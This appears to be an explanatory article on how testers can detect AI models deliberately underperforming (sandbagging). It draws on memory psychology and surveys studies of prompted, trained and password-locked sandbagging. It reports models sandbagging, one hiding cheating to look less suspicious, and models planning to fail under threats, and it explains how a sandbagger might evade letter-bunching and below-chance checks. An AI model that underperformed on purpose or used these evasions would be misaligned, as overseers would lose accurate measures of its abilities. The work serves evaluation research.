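Newer models also underperform when told to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol were told to underperform. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly.

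A model told to hide its ability may do so only if it believes that the test has consequences. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) instructed Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, to hide its ability when a high score could count against it. They gave it ordinary data-analysis questions, with a note that high scores would be taken as a sign of dangerous ability. Kimi sandbagged on 43% of the questions, and on many of the others it expressed doubt about the note in its thinking. After fine-tuning on invented documents that presented the consequences as real, it sandbagged on 96%. It never sandbagged without the note.

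Researchers have also trained models to underperform, to see whether testers can tell. In an exercise run by Taylor and colleagues, one team prepared five models, two of them password-locked, and a second team tried to find those two. After 160 hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the locked models and flagged all three harmless ones, which the first team had given odd habits such as overusing double negatives. When the second team could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

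There is much less evidence that models sandbag without being asked to. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, lists its findings in *Scheming research*. In April 2025 it reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini sandbagged when doing so helped them pursue their goals. In September 2025 it found evidence of sandbagging in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that also showed strong signs of recognising tests. In March 2026 it reported low rates of sandbagging in GPT-5.4. Apollo designs its scenarios to give models a reason to misbehave, so these results don't show how often models sandbag in ordinary use.

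*Section 4b*, part of an unofficial set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists one possible case from April 2026. The model had used administrator access to find the correct answers to a prediction task, which let it build unfairly accurate predictors. It then submitted a less accurate one "so as to appear less suspicious". But the model was hiding its cheating, which is different from hiding an ability.

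Haroen and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models for a related behaviour. In tests where misbehaving could save the models from a threat such as being shut down, they found no model that behaved well only because it suspected that someone was watching. The UK's AI Security Institute found no case of GPT-6 Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being told to, although OpenAI warns in its system card that models may act differently in simulations. But Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra sandbags on safety tasks it dislikes.

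### Why a score below chance takes knowledge

When someone claims to have lost their memory after an injury, a court or an insurer may want to know whether the loss is real. In symptom validity testing, an examiner might show the person a series of pictures, then show each one beside a new picture and ask which is familiar. Someone who remembers nothing should choose correctly about half the time. Someone who does much worse must remember many of the pictures, because avoiding the right picture that often requires recognizing it.

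The binomial sum applied earlier to Lykken's test also gives the probability that a guesser would do so badly. For 35 or fewer right answers to 100 two-option questions, it is

P(35 or fewer) = Σ C(100, i) × 0.5¹⁰⁰, summed from i = 0 to 35,

which comes to about 0.002. In other words, about two in every 1,000 people with no memory of the pictures would score that low.

However, scores below chance are rare even among people who feign memory loss, which is why clinicians combine several tests (Cacioli, 2026, *Below-Chance Blindness*). Someone who remembers every picture but deliberately picks the wrong one 60% of the time has only an 18% chance of scoring 35 or lower. Someone who picks the wrong picture half the time can't be told apart by score from someone with no memory. The test therefore mainly catches people who underestimate how well a guesser does.

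Most tests for AI models offer more than two options per question, which lowers the chance score and leaves less room to score below it. On 100 ten-option questions, a guesser averages ten right answers. A model would have to get two or fewer right for its score to be about as unlikely from guessing as 35 out of 100 on two-option questions.

Factual questions, unlike a pair of neutral pictures, can have tempting wrong options. A model that has learned a popular misconception may choose it every time without trying to fail. Laubrock's models ranked texts backwards because they followed a misleading rule of thumb. A score below chance is therefore good evidence of hidden knowledge only if the model gets the same kind of question right when it has no reason to fail.

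### Three small models told to underperform

Cacioli tested whether models score below chance when told to do badly. The models were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which have 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 MMLU-Pro questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics) under four kinds of instruction, for 24,000 trials in total. MMLU-Pro is a hard test with ten options per question. The models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first.

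Cacioli publicly registered the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting any data. Three models were each told to underperform in four subjects, which gave 12 scores. To pass the first test of the idea, at least three scores had to be significantly below the 10% expected from guessing, which with 500 questions meant roughly 6% or lower. None was below chance, and the lowest was Llama's 15.6% in law.

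The table gives each model's average over the four subjects, calculated from Cacioli's results. For the last two instructions, each model received only about a third of the questions.

| Instruction | Qwen-2.5-7B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 45.4% | 42.0% | 40.2% |
| Deliberately underperform | 43.5% | 39.5% | 26.0% |
| Disagree with the consensus | 38.2% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
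| Pick the least likely answer | 5.7% | 4.9% | 21.2% |

Qwen and Phi mostly kept their original answers when told to underperform, repeating between 61% and 89% of them, depending on the subject. But both scored far below chance when told to pick the answer least likely to be correct.

Cacioli states that these low scores would meet the strict significance threshold of the main test. Taken separately, only four of the eight scores are low enough, since each is based on only about 167 questions. Qwen's 12.0% in law is above chance. Over the four subjects together, however, random guessing would produce a score as low as either model's less than once in 10,000 attempts.

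Qwen and Phi could therefore identify which answers to avoid, but they did not avoid them when instructed to underperform. Cacioli suggests that picking the least likely option is a well-defined task, whereas a model can underperform in many ways, such as by answering carelessly. Another possible reason is that the two models' training discourages deliberately bad answers.

### Answers that bunched on certain letters

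Llama followed the instruction to underperform. It changed between half and three-quarters of its answers, but mostly by favouring letters in the middle of the list. It chose E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%.

Cacioli measured the bunching with normalised entropy, the entropy of the letters chosen divided by its maximum, ln 10. A value of 1 means a model chooses all ten letters equally often, and 0 means it always chooses the same one. Llama's value fell from 0.977 when it answered normally to 0.793 when it was told to underperform. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, the instruction to underperform raised its accuracy by 32.7 percentage points.

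A model that chooses letters without regard to the question can't be expected to score below chance. Its expected score is

Σ (share of correct answers at each letter) × (share of the model's choices at that letter).

If the correct answers are spread evenly over ten letters, this is always 10%, whichever letters the model prefers.

The options had stayed in the same order, so the wrong answers listed under E and F might simply have been attractive. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, tested this with the same models and the same 2,000 questions. The follow-up shifted each question's options together by one to nine places, wrapping those at the end round to the start. Each model answered both versions, normally and when told to underperform.

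Qwen and Phi again mostly failed to follow the instruction. Llama's accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7% and its normalised entropy from 0.972 to 0.681. It chose E for 51.2% of the questions with the options in their original order and for 49.9% after the options had moved. The shares for F and G were also nearly unchanged. Llama's answers therefore bunched according to the letters or their positions rather than the content of the options. The experiment can't separate the effects of letter and position, because E was always the fifth option.

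For individual questions, the result was less clear and officially counted as ambiguous. Cacioli had preregistered the criterion that if Llama was choosing by letter, it should give the same letter for both versions of more than half the questions. It did so for 37.3%. For 19.7% it chose the same answer under its new letter, and for the remaining 43.0% it did neither.

The 37.3% figure is weak evidence about individual questions. If Llama had drawn each letter at random in the same proportions, the two letters would still have matched about 31% of the time. Cacioli accepts that the criterion was badly chosen and relies more on the stable overall pattern.

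The content still made some difference. Even when told to underperform, Llama leaned towards the right answer. In the reordered version, it chose E 72.1% of the time when E was correct and about 47% of the time when E was wrong (inferred from the overall figures). When A was correct, Llama was right only 4.3% of the time, because it seldom chose A.

Cacioli proposes a drop in entropy as a sign of sandbagging that testers can easily measure from a model's answers alone. This check would have caught Llama, but models often favour certain letters even when answering honestly, so testers need a baseline for comparison. In the first experiment, Phi chose J 18.8% of the time without the instruction and 28.9% with it, but the second experiment did not reproduce that pattern. We also don't know how often other stressful prompts make a model bunch its answers on a few letters when it isn't sandbagging.

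Training a model to score lower can also make it favour one answer letter. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on a weaker model's answers and could adjust how strongly this training affected it. At the strongest setting, 97% of the new errors were answers of D. The same method made two Llama models favour A. The weaker model had spread its answers almost evenly across the letters, so the trained models did not copy these preferences from it.

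Much of the effect came from a nearly constant increase in the model's score for D. When Gan and colleagues subtracted the average change in each letter's score, the share of D answers fell from 70% to 13%. Accuracy rose from 52.6% to 73.2%, still well below the original 89.4%. Someone who knew about the letter check could therefore hide most of the bunching on D and keep a substantial part of the drop in accuracy.

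### How low avoidance should go

Few models know every answer, so even a model that avoids every answer it knows will get some questions right. A simple calculation, which is not in Cacioli's paper, estimates how many. The correction for guessing described earlier turns a model's normal accuracy *p* into the share *k* of answers that it knows. With ten options, that share is

k = (p − 0.1) / 0.9.

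If the model avoids every answer it knows and guesses the rest, it is right only on the lucky guesses:

avoidance accuracy = 0.1(1 − k).

For example, Qwen's normal accuracy in psychology was 63.2%. This implies it knew 59% of the answers and guessed the other 41%, so its accuracy when avoiding the right answer should be about 4.1%. The observed figure was 5.4%. The calculation gives the following results for all four subjects.

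| Subject | Qwen's normal accuracy | Implied knowledge *k* | Predicted when avoiding | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.338 | 0.264 | 0.074 | 0.030 |
| Law | 0.300 | 0.222 | 0.078 | 0.120 |
| Psychology | 0.632 | 0.591 | 0.041 | 0.054 |
| Economics | 0.546 | 0.496 | 0.050 | 0.024 |
| Average | 0.454 | 0.393 | 0.061 | 0.057 |

The average fits the prediction well, but the separate subjects do not, and the differences in physics and law are larger than sampling error would usually produce. Partial knowledge may be one reason. A model that can't pick out the right answer may still rate it as plausible and avoid it when asked for the least likely option, which would push the score below the prediction, as in physics. Partial knowledge can't explain the law result, where Qwen avoided the right answer less often than a random guesser would.

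The same calculation predicts 6.4% for Phi, which scored 4.9%, and 6.7% for Llama, which scored 21.2%. Llama evidently could not carry out the instruction reliably. Researchers who tested only Llama might have wrongly concluded that it knew little, because its score was far too high to reveal its knowledge.

Comparing two opposed instructions has a precedent in memory research. In 1991 the psychologist Larry Jacoby described an experiment in which people read some words and later heard others. Under one instruction, they accepted any word from either part. Under the other, they accepted only the words they had heard and rejected those they had read. Someone who clearly recollects reading a word will accept it under the first instruction and reject it under the second, while someone who merely finds it familiar may accept it under both. Subtracting the acceptance rate for read words under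 the second instruction from the rate under the first therefore estimates how often people recollect reading them.

In Cacioli's experiment, lucky guesses take the place of familiarity, because they raise the score equally under both instructions. Subtracting the avoidance accuracy from the normal accuracy removes them:

[k + 0.1(1 − k)] − 0.1(1 − k) = k.

For Qwen, this gives 0.454 − 0.057 = 0.397, close to the 0.393 implied by its normal accuracy alone. For Llama, the subtraction gives 0.19 and normal accuracy gives 0.33. Llama's two estimates disagree because the subtraction works only if the model follows both instructions.

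Opposed instructions might also catch a careless sandbagger. Suppose a model scores at chance on a normal test, but far below chance when asked for the least likely answers. The second score would show that the model had hidden knowledge on the normal test. To avoid detection, the model would have to realise that a low score on the second test is evidence of ability, and score at chance there too.

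### Larger models that do fall below chance

Gan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer 250 four-option reasoning questions at a given percentage of their normal ability.

| Requested level | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | Not reported |

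D was the correct answer least often, for 23.7% of the questions, so a model that picked letters without regard to the question should score at least that much on average. A score of 1.2% means three right answers out of 250, which is practically impossible by guessing. Misconceptions can't explain it either, because both models had answered nearly all of the same questions correctly. They must have used their knowledge of the right answers to avoid them. Gan and colleagues note that this still doesn't prove intent, and in this case the researchers had asked for low scores.

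Neither model could hit the requested level. When the requested level was 40%, Claude should have scored about 39% but scored 22.4%, and a tester who saw only that result would think it was guessing. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers requested eight different accuracies on 200 questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash came comparatively close. The ability to hit a requested score matters because a sandbagging model that can reliably score 25% on a four-option test can pass as ignorant.

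A different instruction led to a low score that neither check would flag. When Gan and colleagues told GPT-5.6 to answer as a beginner would, its accuracy fell from 96.8% to 32.0%. The lower score was still above chance, and the model spread its answers fairly evenly over the four letters.

Threats can have a similar effect to instructions. In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) gave models a document warning that developers would remove some of the models' abilities if they scored high. A plain version of the warning changed the scores very little. Another AI model then rewrote it repeatedly to make it more effective. These are the results on 600 arithmetic questions and 600 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, all with four options.

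| Model | Arithmetic, normal | Arithmetic, threatened | MMLU, normal | MMLU, threatened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.8% | 4.0% | 81.8% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2% | 8.3% | 73.5% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8% | 26.5% | 80.3% | 57.3% |

On arithmetic, GPT-4o-mini's and Llama's scores fell far below chance, while Claude's fell to near chance. A test for below-chance scores would have flagged the first two models but not Claude, even though Claude's score had dropped by 73 points. On MMLU, it would have flagged none of the three.

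Chaudhary also examined the models' thinking. Among the MMLU questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly without the threat, it showed signs of planning to fail on many but still gave the right answer on 78%. In one case it wrote that it would choose B but submitted the correct option instead. Chaudhary concludes that the model's knowledge overrode its plan. The figure probably overstates how often it had such a plan, because the method also counted thinking that only showed awareness of being tested.

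Chaudhary argues that the models were protecting themselves rather than following orders, partly on the grounds that the plain warning had no effect. But that warning only described a consequence, whereas some of the rewritten ones also ordered the model not to exceed a certain score, so obedience could explain part of the drop. In a further experiment, replacing the thinking behind the wrong answers with thinking from the normal test restored the right answer in 99.3% of cases. The replacement thinking had usually already worked out the answer, however, so this result is less informative than it seems.

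### What small models told to fail cannot show

Cacioli's models had to answer immediately with a letter, so any avoidance of the correct answer had to happen without written reasoning. Chaudhary's models could work out a sum first and then choose a different option. This may help explain why an arithmetic test produced scores below chance and MMLU-Pro did not, though the models, questions and instructions also differed. Cacioli also used compressed versions of the models, and compression may have strengthened their preference for certain letters.

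*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that models that reason and follow instructions better are more prone to sandbag when told to. Cacioli therefore limits the conclusions to small models and expects that stronger ones may avoid answers based on their content. The results for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro confirm that some can, so a check for favoured letters may not detect sandbagging in such models.

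An instruction also sets how badly a model should do, which a sandbagging model would otherwise choose for itself. A model told to "pick the least likely answer" is being asked for the lowest possible score. A model trying to appear weak would have no reason to score that low, and would do better to match the score of an ordinary weaker model. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.9% on WMDP, far above the 25% expected from guessing, even though OpenAI had told it to underperform.

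## Fast relearning as evidence of stored ability

If a sandbagging model scores like an ordinary weaker one, its answers don't show that it could do better. Testers can train it briefly on the task and see how quickly it improves. Psychologists have measured memory in a similar way since the 1880s, by timing how long people take to relearn something.

### Savings in relearning

Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), reported experiments in which he was the only participant. He memorised lists of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without a mistake. After a delay of between 20 minutes and a month, he learned the same lists again to the same standard. If the first learning takes *L* seconds and the relearning takes *R*, then

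savings = (L − R) / L.

Someone who takes 1,000 seconds to learn something and 660 seconds to relearn it has saved 34%. Ebbinghaus also subtracted the time he spent on the final recitations from the denominator, *L* (the original learning time), because memory can't shorten those recitations.

After 19 minutes, Ebbinghaus could relearn a list in 58% less time than he had first needed. The savings were about 34% after a day and about 20% after a month. If he could no longer recite a list, he would have scored zero on a recall test, but the savings still measured how much of it he had kept.

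People might also relearn a list faster because they have become better at learning lists. To find out how much of the saving comes from memory, an experimenter needs to know how fast the same person would learn a similar new list.

### Savings without recall or recognition

Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, describe how the psychologist T. O. Nelson compared relearning old pairs with learning new ones in 1971. People learned pairs of a number and a noun, such as 17 and "queen", and took a memory test some time later. Nelson then took the pairs they had missed, shuffled some of the numbers and nouns into new pairs, and had people study the result. All the pairs used familiar numbers and nouns, so any advantage for the unchanged pairs had to come from memory of the pairing. In 1978 Nelson found such an advantage even for pairs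 that people had neither recalled nor recognised.

Groninger and Groninger suspected that his design favoured savings over recognition, because he had used recall tests both to teach the pairs and to measure savings. They therefore had 35 students learn 20 number-noun pairs through recognition tests. Two to four weeks later, the students tried twice to recall the noun for each number, then matched all the numbers with all the nouns. Finally, they studied the unchanged and shuffled pairs once and had eight seconds to recall each noun.

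| Result before relearning | Unchanged pairs recalled | Shuffled pairs recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised but not recalled | 60.0% | 27.3% |
| Neither recalled nor recognised | 38.3% | 25.3% |

The difference in the second row supports Nelson's finding. Old pairs may have made new ones harder to learn, as when "96–chair" interferes with "96–book". This interference would exaggerate the savings, but it could happen only if memory still held some trace of the old pair.

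Groninger and Groninger conclude that savings can detect weaker memories than recognition can. But their matching test only marked each pair right or wrong, and a student who matched a noun with the wrong number might then have had to mismatch another number too. A graded recognition score might have detected some of the same memories.

Savings are also much better evidence about a group of items than about any one item. Students learned a quarter of the shuffled pairs after seeing them once, so relearning one forgotten pair that quickly is weak evidence that it was still stored in memory.

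### The same argument for models

Similarly, if very little training takes a language model from a low score to a high one, the model probably had most of the ability already, because a few examples can't teach a complex skill from scratch.

Ebbinghaus could compare his relearning time with the time he had first taken, but no one knows how much of a model's pre-training went into a given skill, so the comparison has to be with a model that lacks the skill. If that model needs 1,000 examples to reach some score and the tested model needs 10, the savings are 99%.

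To test whether brief training brings out hidden abilities, researchers need models known to have them. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used models that, without a password, did about as badly as a much weaker model. They count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. For a test of translating French words, a password or an instruction to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but a French–English dictionary is not.

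The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on correct demonstrations, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, one demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the models needed a few hundred demonstrations to recover as much. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a one-letter answer gives the model less information to learn from and is easier to memorise. Slow improvement on a multiple-choice test is therefore weaker evidence that an ability is missing than slow improvement on a task with long answers.

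A lock added to a finished model might be unusually easy to undo, so Greenblatt and colleagues also trained some very small models from scratch to be locked, on a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked by later fine-tuning, but the amount was still small.

### Gains that the examples could not have taught

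Greenblatt and colleagues note that without a password to show that a model still has an ability, it can be unclear whether fine-tuning brought out the hidden ability or taught it again. Gains that the training examples could not have taught are the most convincing evidence that the ability was already there.

Training locked models on demonstrations in one area of mathematics restored their performance in the others, often including areas that the researchers had locked with different passwords. When the researchers trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B, though often well below their full ability. They could not have learned to outperform Llama 7B just by copying it.

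Fabien Roger, one of the researchers, reports in an informal post, *Hypotheses for what is going on*, that training a locked mathematics model for 200 steps on two answers from a weak model made it better at mathematics. Two poor answers can't teach much mathematics, so the training must have worked mostly by weakening the lock. Roger traces about half of the effect to the parts of the answers that a good solver would also have written. The effect appeared only with some starting models, and Roger calls many of the results preliminary.

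In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) restored hidden abilities without fine-tuning the models. Their method shifts a model's hidden states along a single direction, towards their value when the model answers honestly. In eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it recovered 94–101% of the difference between sandbagged and honest performance.

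Le and colleagues found the direction using school science questions, then used it to bring out hazardous knowledge on WMDP. School science does not teach that knowledge, so the models must have stored it already. However, the direction differed depending on whether the sandbagging came from a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a tester who doesn't know the cause could choose the wrong one.

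### Training in the auditing game

Fine-tuning is still the most widely used method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). The investigators in the exercise run by Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, also used it to look for the two locked models among the five.

Before the investigators could train the models, they were confident that Cedar was the only one fit for release. But Cedar was a sandbagger that had learned to imitate a weaker model, and nothing in its answers revealed this. The table shows how likely the investigators thought it was that each model was sandbagging. These figures are probably exaggerated, because under the rules a sandbagger counted as caught only at 90% or more and an honest model as cleared only at 50% or less.

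| Model | Actual status | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The investigators judged only Oak correctly in the first phase, and only Cedar and Maple in the second. For each test they tried, they took one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem correctly and repeatedly trained the model under investigation on it. Cedar improved so much, on so many tests, that they correctly identified it.

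The testers ran out of time before they could train any model on the hacking tasks. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking, so they wrongly concluded that it was not sandbagging. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one correct demonstration of a hacking task, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points. One demonstration of the right task was thus enough to restore every sandbagger's performance.

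Some honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, so the investigators remained suspicious of it. A small model they knew to be honest gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks, and it gained just as much after training on a programming example. Most models rose to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses. Their opponent always replied with the same moves, so a model could win by copying the demonstration.

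Even when a model is sandbagging, its gain from training can overstate how much ability it was hiding. Training raised Oak's hacking score by 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so about 22 points came from something other than removing the lock. The investigators also saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one that improved most on the test, so lucky scores raised the measured gain for both honest and sandbagging models.

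### Other reasons for a fast gain

A demonstration may only teach a model what form the answer should take. The model fine-tuned on medical questions, for instance, regained most of its lost trivia answers after seeing four worked examples. A short training run could have the same effect. The recovered answers would then show that the model had stored them, but not that it had been hiding them.

A model may also learn fast because it has related skills. Someone who speaks Spanish will learn Italian faster than someone who speaks only Japanese, even if neither knew any Italian before. A model that knows several programming languages may likewise need only a few examples to use a new one. In that case, even the more modest conclusion that the ability was already there is wrong.

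Finally, as with the censored models, the training may have helped the model retrieve what it knew rather than removing a deliberate restraint. Taylor and colleagues think some of their honest models may have been performing below their full ability before the game began. They suggest training those models to full performance first would probably have helped the investigators.

### Which models to compare

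Nelson used shuffled pairs to measure how much people would learn from one look at a pair they had never studied. To interpret a model's gain, testers similarly need to know how much an honest model would improve from the same demonstration.

One option is to give the same training to honest models of similar size and skill. In the auditing game, the only model the investigators knew to be honest was much smaller than some of the suspect models. A larger model might gain less from the training because it already does well, or more because it learns faster from one example.

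A developer could instead compare the model with an earlier version of it, saved before the training that might have caused the sandbagging. This controls for size and general skill, but outside testers may not have access to an earlier version. If the earlier version was already sandbagging, both versions would improve and the comparison would not reveal the sandbagging.

The option closest to Nelson's is to have the suspected model itself learn something new, such as programming in an invented language. If it improves much faster on the task it may already know than on the new one, its general speed of learning doesn't explain the gain. Making the two tasks equally hard is difficult.

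The number of comparison models also matters. Suppose testers train a suspect and *n* honest models in the same way. If the suspect is honest too, and no different from the others in how it learns, the probability that it shows the largest gain is

1 / (n + 1).

With the auditing game's three honest models and the small reference model, that figure is one in five. Testers would need 19 honest models to bring it down to 5%. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their exercise was too small to estimate the method's error rate.

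### Adding noise to the parameters

Another way to disturb a learned restraint is to add random noise to a model's parameters. If the restraint is more fragile than the ability it hides, a little noise might break the restraint first. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which noise sometimes raised the scores of sandbagging models, while honest models tended to get worse. The measure is

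improvement ratio = best accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise.

When they tried a version of this after the game, the average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they were performing well. The difference was statistically significant, but the ratios overlapped too much to show reliably whether a model was sandbagging. In models that had only been instructed to underperform, the ratio was typically about 2. Noise therefore seems to detect sandbagging much better in models instructed to underperform than in models trained to do so.

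A ratio slightly above 1 can also be due to chance, because the measure picks the best of several results. Suppose noise has no effect on a model whose true accuracy is 50%, and testers run the model at five noise levels with 100 different questions each time. The highest of the five scores will average about 56%, which gives a ratio of about 1.12. Using the same questions each time and averaging over repeated runs reduces this error, but testers still need the ratio for honest models measured the same way as a comparison.

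### When training brings no gain

Ebbinghaus was trying to relearn his lists, but someone feigning memory loss could relearn slowly on purpose. Supervised fine-tuning is harder to resist in this way because it directly changes the model's parameters to make the correct answer more likely. Reinforcement learning depends more on the model's behavior, since it can only reward good answers the model produces.

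Greenblatt and colleagues encountered this problem in locked models that weren't trying to resist. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the models' hidden ability in programming but much less in mathematics, because there the models imitated one so weak that they rarely produced a correct solution that training could reward. Taylor and colleagues warn that a sandbagging model could deliberately underperform consistently enough to cause the same problem.

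Testers may also lack correct demonstrations, especially if the model is more capable than they are. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) studied this problem using models trained to sandbag on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. Weaker models supplied the demonstrations and judged the answers. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the sandbagging models to exploit flaws in the judging. Training them first on the weak demonstrations broke the sandbagging behavior, and reinforcement learning then restored the rest of their performance.

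This worked only when the models couldn't distinguish training from later use. When they could, they sometimes performed well during training and went back to sandbagging afterwards. Testers who measured performance only during training would see the hidden ability but wrongly think they had removed the sandbagging. Real cases might also be harder to fix. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* notes that the tasks took only one step and that sandbagging added by fine-tuning may be more superficial than sandbagging a model develops on its own.

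### Relearning after unlearning

A developer who uses unlearning wants the knowledge gone, so fast relearning would be a sign of failure. Greenblatt and colleagues cite growing evidence that many unlearning methods only hide dangerous abilities, which the right prompts can often still bring out. Taylor and colleagues add that a developer who uses such a method could accidentally create a sandbagging model.

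After unlearning, some models in Dingeto's experiments did not give the correct answers or appear to recognise them. Nelson's participants also failed to recall or recognise some of their pairs, yet they relearned those pairs faster than they learned new ones. A model's relearning speed might therefore reveal knowledge that a recognition test misses.

The speed of relearning is hard to interpret if the model knows the rest of the subject, because a model that still understands biology will quickly learn a missing biological fact. Researchers could avoid this problem by teaching invented facts to one copy of a model, applying unlearning, and then comparing how fast that copy and an untaught copy learn those facts. The untaught copy should go through the same unlearning procedure, because unlearning can also damage a model's ability to learn about a subject, which would hide some of the taught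 copy's advantage.

A stricter test is to retrain the model on half of the removed facts and ask about the other half. If the facts are unrelated, learning that Hoibalbali cures one invented disease can't teach the model what cures another. Any facts from the other half that the model can now recall must still have been stored in its parameters. If it recalls none, it may have lost them, or the retraining may not have been enough to make them accessible.

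## Combining tests to tell ignorance, failed retrieval and withholding apart

No single test separates all four causes of a wrong answer. For instance, brief training can show that a model already had most of a skill, but not whether it was failing to retrieve the skill, too cautious to use it, or hiding it. Testers can narrow down the causes by combining tests that have different limitations.

### What each cause predicts

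Suppose a model has done badly on a set of factual questions. Each cause predicts different results on six tests.

| Test | Never stored | Stored but not retrieved | Withheld out of caution | Withheld deliberately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: ask again | Wrong or "I don't know" | Wrong or "I don't know" | "I don't know" or a vague answer | Whatever the model chooses |
| Recognition: force a choice between options | Chance | Usually above chance | Above chance | Whatever the model chooses, even below chance |
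| Cueing: supply the original passage | Still wrong | Often right | Often right | Whatever the model chooses |
| Changed incentives: stop penalising errors, then stop penalising high scores | More guesses, few of them right | Little change | More right answers once errors cost nothing | More right answers once high scores cost nothing |
| Internal recognition: read the hidden states | Near chance | Probably above chance | Above chance | Above chance, unless training has removed the signal |
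| Brief training | No faster than an ignorant model | Faster | Faster | Faster |

The next table shows which pairs of causes each test can separate.

| Pair of causes | Recall | Recognition | Cueing | Changed incentives | Internal recognition | Brief training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stored or not retrieved | No | Yes | Yes | No | Probably | Usually |
| Never stored or cautious | No | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes | Usually |
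| Never stored or deliberate | No | Only below chance | No | If the model believes the change | Usually | Usually |
| Not retrieved or cautious | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Not retrieved or deliberate | No | Only below chance | No | If the model believes the change | No | No |
| Cautious or deliberate | No | Only below chance | No | If the model believes the change | No | No |

Recognition, cueing, internal recognition and brief training mainly show whether the model has stored the answers. Changing the incentives can show why it isn't giving them, so a diagnosis usually needs both kinds of test.

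A model might name "The Stone Roses" as the band that made its debut at the Boardwalk, pick "The Smiths" from a list, and still get the band wrong after reading the original passage. These answers suggest ignorance, but ignorance is a poor explanation if the right option can be identified from the model's hidden states on this question and most others like it. The tester then gives the same questions to a fresh copy of the model and tells it that high scores will have no consequences. If the copy answers correctly, the model was probably withholding. If it doesn't, the model may be unable to retrieve the answers, or it may not believe the tester.

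A lack of change is also weak evidence against caution, because the models in Moon's experiments barely adjusted to the penalties they were told about. And a model can have more than one problem at once. For example, it might retrieve an answer only weakly and then withhold it because it is unsure.

### Why clinicians look for more than one failure

Clinical neuropsychologists face a similar problem when someone claiming compensation for a head injury scores badly on a memory test. They use performance validity tests, which look difficult but are easy enough that most people with real impairments pass. In *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment*, Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues (2021) report that a panel of 20 specialists recommended that each test wrongly fail no more than about 10% of people performing honestly.

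Even with that limit, one failure is weak evidence. Sweet and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of honest clinic patients with no motive to feign failed a single test. Taking several tests makes this likely. If an honest person takes five independent tests, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, the chance of failing at least one is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

The chance of failing at least two tests is about 8%, so the panel gives two or more failures much more weight than one, unless the person has a severe condition such as dementia. But the panel accepts even one score significantly below chance as evidence of deliberate avoidance.

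In practice the tests are correlated. *Cumulative False Positive Rates Given Multiple Performance Validity Tests* (Bilder, Sugar and Hellemann, 2014) reports an average correlation of 0.31 across 22 studies. These are the estimated chances that an honest person fails a given number of eight tests.

| Tests failed, out of eight | If independent | If correlated at 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 18.7% | 20.2% |
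| Three or more | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| Four or more | 0.5% | 4.1% |

The correlation barely affects the chance of two failures, but it makes four or more failures about eight times as likely. Someone who assumed independence would therefore be far too confident about a person who failed four tests.

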